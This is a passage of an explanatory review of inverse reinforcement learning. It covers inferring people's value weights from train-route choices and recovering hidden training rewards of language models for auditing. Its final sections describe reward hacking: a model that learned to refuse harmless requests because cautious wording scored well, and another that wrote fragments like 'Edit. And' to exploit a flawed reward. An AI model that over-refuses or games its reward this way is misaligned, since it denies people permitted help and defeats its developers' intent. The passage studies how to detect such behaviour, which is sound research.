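4. Repeat these steps, keeping a small collection of good solutions and sometimes adding or removing a group to look for better ones.

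The data come from a survey of 388 people in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The choices are survey answers, not records of journeys.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used rules to generate the value comparisons instead of collecting human judgments. The faster route was better for time, and the cheaper one was better for cost. A route was more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where neither route was better on both comfort measures, the model could rank either one as more comfortable.

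With everyone in one group, the model matched 80.7% of choices on average and put almost all the weight on comfort. With three groups, it matched 84.5%. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
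| Mainly time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Mainly cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |

The algorithm wasn't given trip purposes, so the differences in purpose between the groups are some independent evidence that the groups are meaningful. Business trips made up 9% of all trips, so a group of 88 would normally include about eight business travellers, but the group that valued time had about 20. The pattern for shopping is much weaker, because the group that valued cost had only about six shoppers, compared with an expected three.

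Even the clearer pattern may not reflect values. Business travellers may care less about price because their employer pays, which would be an unrecorded cause of their choices. The same person might also choose differently on a shopping trip. All nine of each participant's choices have the same recorded trip purpose, so the data can't separate lasting values from the circumstances of one trip.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues chose three groups partly by judgment. Their measure divides the smallest disagreement between any two groups by the average share of choices the model gets wrong. It was highest for two groups, but they preferred three because the model with two groups matched only 81.5% of choices, little more than the model with one.

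They also trained an ordinary reward network that ignored named values and treated everyone as one person. It matched 96.4% of choices, but its internal scores agreed with the value comparisons only about half the time. They conclude that people's choices are too complicated for a weighted sum of a few simple values to explain fully. Some of the gap may also come from this network fitting random variation in the survey choices. The value comparisons didn't constrain it, and these figures measure fit to those choices, not prediction of new ones.

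### Why the weights are hard to interpret

The value comparisons determine which route is more comfortable but not by how much, so many groundings agree with every comparison. Some of these explain people's overall choices much better than others.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that their model matched 75.0% of choices with one group when it learned the groundings first and then the weights, compared with 80.7% when it learned both together. Learning both together lets the model adjust what comfort means to make the weights fit. The high weight on comfort may therefore partly reflect how the model adjusted the comfort score, or how it handled the 28% of cases without a comfort label.

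In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) warn that the weights depend on the units used to measure the values. In their example, a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1. A city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, for a weighted total of −5.6. A motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2, for a total of −5.4, so the driver prefers the motorway.

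If we multiply all the efficiency scores by ten, the weight on efficiency must fall from 2 to 0.2 to give the same totals. Efficiency then seems to count a fifth as much as sustainability instead of twice as much, although every choice is the same. We can compare the weights of two people who share a set of groundings, but saying that someone values comfort more than money requires an agreed scale for both.

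The 2026 paper extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Each value has its own reward function, which scores every action in every state, and a trajectory's score for that value is the sum of the rewards along it. The method first learns the reward functions from comparisons of how well trajectories serve each value, because the best behaviour alone may not show how poorer options rank. It then infers the weight an agent gives each value from the trajectories the agent chooses.

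Both of the paper's test cases are simulations. One is a firefighting scenario in which the meaning of the values is particularly hard to learn. The other is a road network inspired by Shanghai in which the values are correlated, making it harder to tell which one explains a choice. These tests can show whether the algorithm works when agents choose by a weighted sum of values, but not whether people choose that way.

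The assumption of shared groundings may also fail. Fairness could mean a balance of give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. If these two people chose differently, the model would attribute the difference to different weights, even if they cared about fairness equally.

### The objection that preferences are not values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are an inadequate representation of human values. A preference for C over B doesn't contain the reasons careful driving is important or show whether the preference is acceptable. For example, when Abbeel and Ng's driver tried to hit other cars, the algorithm recovered a positive weight on collisions. This correctly described the driver's aim, but nobody should build a car that pursues it.

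They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose the courier can't decide between a faster route and a safer one. If she valued the two equally, making the faster one slightly faster should lead her to choose it. If she still can't decide, no fixed weights describe her values. A survey that makes her pick one route will record a preference anyway.

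Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A delivery system would then follow the agreed safety rules, even if the courier or her customers preferred speed.

A good reply is that choices can be evidence about values without being identical to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) accept that people may not reason by adding up weighted scores, but suggest that a model that does so could still represent the results of their reasoning accurately enough for a machine to use. They plan to test this in real situations. The field experiments in economics give the reply some support in narrow domains, because models of preferences predicted how people would respond to a change.

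A ranking method can also learn from comparisons based on an agreed standard, such as a safety board's ranking of the courier's routes, just as it learns from personal preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' separate comparisons for each value are similar, since they concern which route is more comfortable, not which one someone would choose.

This addresses much of the concern about reasons and acceptability, if people can agree on the standards and apply them consistently. It doesn't solve the problem of incommensurable values, because a weighted sum still puts every value on one scale. A method could let judges call two options incomparable, but a machine that had to pick a route would then need another rule.

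## Tests on language models whose training reward is known

Unlike a train traveller, a language model trained on a known reward allows a direct test of inverse reinforcement learning:

1. Start with a language model and a reward function that can score any text.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train the model to write texts that score highly. The trained model is the demonstrator.
3. Give the same prompts to the original model and the trained one, and collect both sets of responses.
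4. Hide the reward, and infer one under which the trained model's responses outscore the original model's.
5. Compare the inferred reward with the hidden one, or train a fresh copy of the original model on the inferred reward and see whether it behaves like the demonstrator.

Most of these tests treat a whole response as one action with one score, so the observer has no transition probabilities or discount factor to get wrong. The demonstrations also come from a model trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Kim and colleagues scripted the demonstrations in their arithmetic experiment.

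Other researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to train language models instead of to audit them, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews this work. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) used it to fine-tune models on example answers. These models did at least as well as models trained to predict the next word, and gave more varied answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) infers a small reward function from demonstrations, using features that a practitioner chooses and names. Neither approach starts from a known reward, so good results don't show that the inferred rewards are correct.

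### Recovering a toxicity reward

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied a maximum-margin method to two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The hidden reward was the output of a toxicity classifier with its sign reversed, so less toxic text scored higher. Training also penalised the models for drifting too far from their original behaviour.

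To infer the reward, they passed each response o through the original language model and took its internal representation h(o), a list of numbers, as the features. They kept the language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on top:

inferred reward = w·h(o) + b

Each training pair had a non-toxic response, representing the trained model, and a toxic one, representing the original model. The weights had to give the non-toxic response the higher score.

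The first test of the method was a toy task in which the 70-million-parameter model completed sentences of the form "The [entity] is [adjective]". The hidden reward was about 0.5 for a non-toxic adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus random noise of up to 0.2 in either direction. Of the model's 500 adjectives, 151 were toxic before reinforcement learning and none were afterwards.

The inferred reward's rank correlation in this task was 0.40, where 1 means the same order as the hidden reward and 0 means no relation. The noise orders the texts within each group randomly, so if the comparison included the noise, even a perfect separation of toxic from non-toxic texts would give a correlation of only about 0.5. In that case, 0.40 means that the inferred reward correctly ordered about 90% of the pairs with one toxic and one non-toxic text.

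Toxic examples were more informative than non-toxic ones. Adding toxic examples to a fixed set of non-toxic ones improved the inferred reward, but adding non-toxic examples to a fixed set of toxic ones made it worse. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that the extra non-toxic examples were too similar to add new information.

The main experiment used 2,000 human-labelled online comments, half of them toxic, with 500 held back for testing. Joselowitz and colleagues counted a comment as non-toxic if its inferred reward was above zero. They report that this rule classified 84.15% of comments correctly for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.52% for the 410-million-parameter model, although the abstract gives the accuracy as "up to 85%".

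An appendix gives lower figures for the test comments. The 70-million-parameter model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of non-toxic comments but only 50% of toxic ones, an average of 74.6%. The 410-million-parameter model's reward correctly classified 74.0% of non-toxic comments and 95.2% of toxic ones, an average of 84.6%. The 84.6% average would fit the abstract, but neither average fits the main text.

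Joselowitz and colleagues also inferred rewards from poorly trained models, whose reinforcement learning had barely changed how toxic their responses were. For the 70-million-parameter model, accuracy fell to 50% because the inferred reward was above zero for every comment. They propose using such failures to detect faulty training.

The 50% figure may understate what this reward had learned. As with T-REX, the training pairs can't determine where zero should be. The failed reward gave one group of comments an average of about 406 and the other about 407, and this difference was slightly larger than the spread within each group. The scores therefore contained some information about toxicity, but a threshold at zero couldn't separate the two groups.

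Finally, Joselowitz and colleagues trained new copies of the models on the inferred rewards. The table shows how often the models then produced toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of prompts. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, it gives averages and standard deviations over 15 runs.

| Training | 70-million model | 410-million model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.38% | 23.65% |
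| On the hidden reward | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 22.16% ± 1.16 |
| On the inferred reward | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 22.29% ± 0.55 |
| On a reward inferred after bad training | 16.51% ± 3.24 | 23.60% ± 0.46 |

For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the hidden one. The larger model's results are much less informative, because even the hidden reward lowered its toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points.

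### A loss without a margin

The paper describes its method as maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning and prints a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which finds a new policy in each round. The account of the training describes something simpler, in which each round fits the linear layer to 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences. This is closer to a ranking method. If x is the non-toxic response's score minus the toxic one's, the printed loss is

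−x if x > 0, and −2x if x < 0.

A pair in the wrong order therefore counts twice as much as one in the right order. Joselowitz and colleagues chose this weighting because preferring a toxic response is the more serious mistake.

But this loss has no fixed margin. The hinge loss stops falling once the better option leads by 1, while this one keeps falling at the same rate as the lead grows. Doubling any weights that give a negative loss lowers the loss further, so no set of weights is best, and the result depends on the size of the training steps and when training stops.

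Joselowitz and colleagues also report setting both the minimum margin and the penalty factor to 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. But the printed formula has no margin term and fixes the penalty factor at 2, so the experiments presumably used a different loss. Anyone repeating them from the paper alone would have to guess its form.

### Did the method recover the reward or learn to recognise toxicity?

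The way Joselowitz and colleagues built the training pairs causes a more serious problem. Suppose an observer studying the courier's values keeps only her careful trips and compares them with other drivers' careless ones. Any method will conclude that she values care, even if she chose her routes at random. Similarly, because the responses were sorted into toxic and non-toxic, a linear layer trained on these pairs will learn to recognise toxicity whether or not the hidden reward influenced the responses.

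The larger model's results fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning hardly reduced its toxicity, so its behaviour contained little evidence of a toxicity reward, yet the reward inferred from it was more accurate than the one inferred from the smaller model.

Accuracy against human labels also can't show whether an inferred reward matches the hidden reward, because the hidden reward makes mistakes. An exact copy would repeat them, but the paper reports that both inferred rewards classified comments slightly better than the hidden reward did. A better test is how often the inferred and hidden rewards agree. For the larger model, they agreed on 72.0% of the test comments, compared with 64.2% for the failed reward that called everything non-toxic.

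From the appendix's figures, we can work out how the hidden reward did on the same comments.

| Reward | Toxic comments recognised | Non-toxic comments recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | About 69% | About 98% | 83.4% |
| Inferred from the 410-million model | 95.2% | 74.0% | 84.6% |

The two classifiers are about equally accurate but make opposite kinds of mistakes. Two unrelated toxicity classifiers with these error rates would agree on about 70% of comments, and agreement could reach at most about 75%, because one labels far more comments toxic than the other. They actually agree on 72%, which is weak evidence that the method learned anything specific to the hidden reward.

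Individual examples show similar differences. When Joselowitz and colleagues removed an insult from a demand to stop editing a web page, the hidden reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13. The smaller model's inferred reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's rose from −8.74 to −2.27, a score that still counts as toxic.

A hidden reward with an unusual feature would allow a clearer test. For example, if the hidden reward also gave higher scores to responses that mention the weather, a correctly recovered reward would do the same, but an ordinary toxicity classifier wouldn't.

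### Eight rewards that fit about equally well

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the inferred reward after each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model. Eight of these rewards performed similarly well, with F1 scores above 0.80 (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are correctly flagged with the share of relevant texts that are flagged). But three of the eight penalised toxic text more heavily, three gave more reward to non-toxic text, and two fell in between.

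The general ambiguity theorems lead us to expect such differences. Joselowitz and colleagues consider them a strength, because the inferred rewards offer several plausible interpretations of the hidden reward and reflect the variety of human preferences. A developer could choose the inferred reward that suits the task or average several of them.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, all eight rewards came from one training run on the same data, with one hidden reward. They differ because training had run for different lengths of time, which isn't evidence that people disagree. Second, some of the differences may come only from a constant added to every score, which wouldn't affect a model trained on the reward. If the rewards instead rank responses differently, models trained on them could behave differently, and an auditor would need to know which one the developer had used.

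### Learning from misranked and near-tied pairs

Many pairs are easy to rank and therefore rule out few rewards. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, concentrate on the difficult ones. Their method, failure-aware inverse reinforcement learning, treats a pair as a failure if the current reward ranks it wrongly or gives the two responses almost the same score. It works as follows:

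1. Score both responses in each pair and calculate the gap.
2. Mark pairs whose gap falls below a threshold as failures. If toxicity labels are available, also mark pairs in which the reward misclassifies a response.
3. Fit the main part of the reward to all the pairs, and a separate correction to the failures only. The final score is the sum of the two.
4. Require a larger margin on the failures, or, in the maximum-entropy version, penalise errors on them more heavily.
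5. Lower the threshold as training continues, so that the method deals with clear mistakes before subtle ones. Gradually reduce the weight on failures as well.

The version that uses only score gaps starts by treating 20% of the pairs as failures and reduces this to zero over 100 rounds.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, again with a toxicity classifier as the hidden reward. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses to highly toxic prompts and always labelled the trained model's response as better. The pairs therefore reflect what reinforcement learning changed, so this is a fairer test than one that sorts responses by toxicity.

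The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one. The last column gives the distance between the inferred and hidden rewards, using a version of STARC that removes differences in scale and zero point. This distance ranges from 0 to 2.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the hidden reward |
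|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, using labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, using labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum margin, using score gaps | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum entropy, using score gaps | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

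Patel and colleagues' table shows that the version using score gaps is the furthest from the hidden reward, although they write that it comes closest. It is still the best at recognising toxicity. The versions that came closer received toxicity labels, which an auditor investigating an unknown reward might not have.

The improvement in classification is clearer. Of 10,000 human-labelled comments, only the failure-aware method classified 1,001 correctly and only the standard method classified 457 correctly, a net gain of 5.4 percentage points for the failure-aware method. When a model was retrained on the inferred rewards, about 6% of its responses were toxic with the failure-aware method and about 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% when it was retrained on the hidden reward.

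They also prove that stricter requirements on failures shrink the feasible reward set, but the smaller set may exclude the true reward. In the maximum margin planning example, requiring B to beat its closest rival, C, by a larger margin than it beat A moved the inferred weights further from the courier's true ones than equal margins did. If a demonstrator values two options almost equally, a method that forces their scores apart will misrepresent those values. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake an ambiguous preference for an error.

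### How certain is the inferred reward?

An observer can estimate how probable each candidate reward is instead of choosing one. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Bayesian method. The method starts with a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, centred on zero, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to update it from comparisons between pairs of responses. It splits the data into five parts and uses the distribution after each part as the starting point for the next.

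The tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the toxicity task, the inferred reward ranked the trained model's response above the original model's in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. On a second task, with a hidden reward for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the volume of the distribution, which was much smaller after five rounds of updating than after one. But accuracy on pairs was 75.2% after five rounds and 76.0% after one, so the smaller volume did not come with better ranking. An exact Bayesian calculation gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, so the difference in volume must come from the approximations or from a difference in the amount of data. An observer with the wrong model can become steadily more confident in a wrong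 answer, as in the example of the unrecorded school on the courier's route.

Uncertainty about the reward helped identify unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, this uncertainty distinguished the affected responses from the others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity score alone did little better than chance. The uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Much of that correlation follows from the method's design, because when a reward is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty about the weights has a larger effect on texts with extreme feature values.

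Retraining exposed errors that didn't show up in the accuracy figures. A model trained on the reward from the first round avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Like Tien and colleagues' robots, it had learned behaviour that scored well only because the reward was wrong. Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent responses and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the hidden reward did.

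### A known behavioural model and five hidden rewards

Language models have an advantage over human demonstrators, because their training procedure suggests a behavioural model. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

P(response after training) = P(response before training) × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of one response but leaves another unchanged, the first must have a reward that is log 2, or about 0.69, higher. Real training only approximates this policy, so the formula isn't exact.

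Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *IR³* to infer a reward from responses alone. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original. They train a reward network to pick out the trained model's response, using the Boltzmann formula over the five responses' scores. The unknown Z and the original model's probabilities cancel. If the formula holds and there is enough data, this identifies the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

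Beigi and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model and ran the test with five hidden rewards, including rewards for safety and helpfulness. The rank correlation between the inferred and hidden rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, which contradicts the paper's table. The two rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order 83.8% to 87.8% of the time. When the researchers trained new models on the inferred rewards, a language model acting as judge preferred the new models' responses to the demonstrator's in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

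This test gives much stronger evidence of recovery than accuracy on toxicity labels, because it compares the inferred scores with the hidden ones and doesn't select responses by quality. Good responses may still score well under all five rewards, so part of the correlation could come from the inferred rewards measuring general quality. One check would be whether each inferred reward matches its own hidden reward better than it matches the other four.

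### Why the training reward may not match the intended values

A method that recovered the training reward perfectly would show an auditor what the developers had rewarded, but not whether that was what they wanted. In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiment, the hidden reward missed about 31% of the toxic comments, and a perfect copy would miss the same ones. The reward inferred from the larger model missed fewer, so in this respect its differences from the hidden reward brought it closer to the intended value.

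A training reward can also leave out something the developers care about. The response "Edit. And" isn't toxic, so a reward that measured only toxicity wouldn't penalise it, but they wouldn't want a model that answers this way.

The trained model's behavior may also fail to reflect the training reward. When reinforcement learning barely changed the 70-million-parameter model, the inferred reward didn't match the hidden one. Joselowitz and colleagues count this as a poor result, but the model hadn't learned to avoid toxic text, so its outputs gave the method little evidence of that preference. A mismatch between the two rewards doesn't by itself show whether the inference or the training failed. Joselowitz and colleagues could tell because they had also measured toxicity before and after training.

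Beigi and colleagues address the gap between training rewards and intended values more directly by studying reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward. In one of their cases, a model had learned to refuse harmless requests because cautious-sounding responses scored well. An accurate reconstruction of the training reward would include this preference for caution without showing that it was a mistake.

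They find such mistakes by breaking the inferred reward into many small features and looking for those that contribute unusually large amounts to the scores of known bad responses. In the refusal case, they found 19 features, including standard refusal phrases and hedging. They then trained the model further with a penalty on these features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 90% of harmful ones.

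The method therefore needs information about intended values that the model's behaviour doesn't provide. Someone has to supply roughly 100 to 500 examples of bad responses that score well. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this requires some idea of what reward hacking looks like in a given setting, which makes the method less useful against kinds nobody has anticipated.
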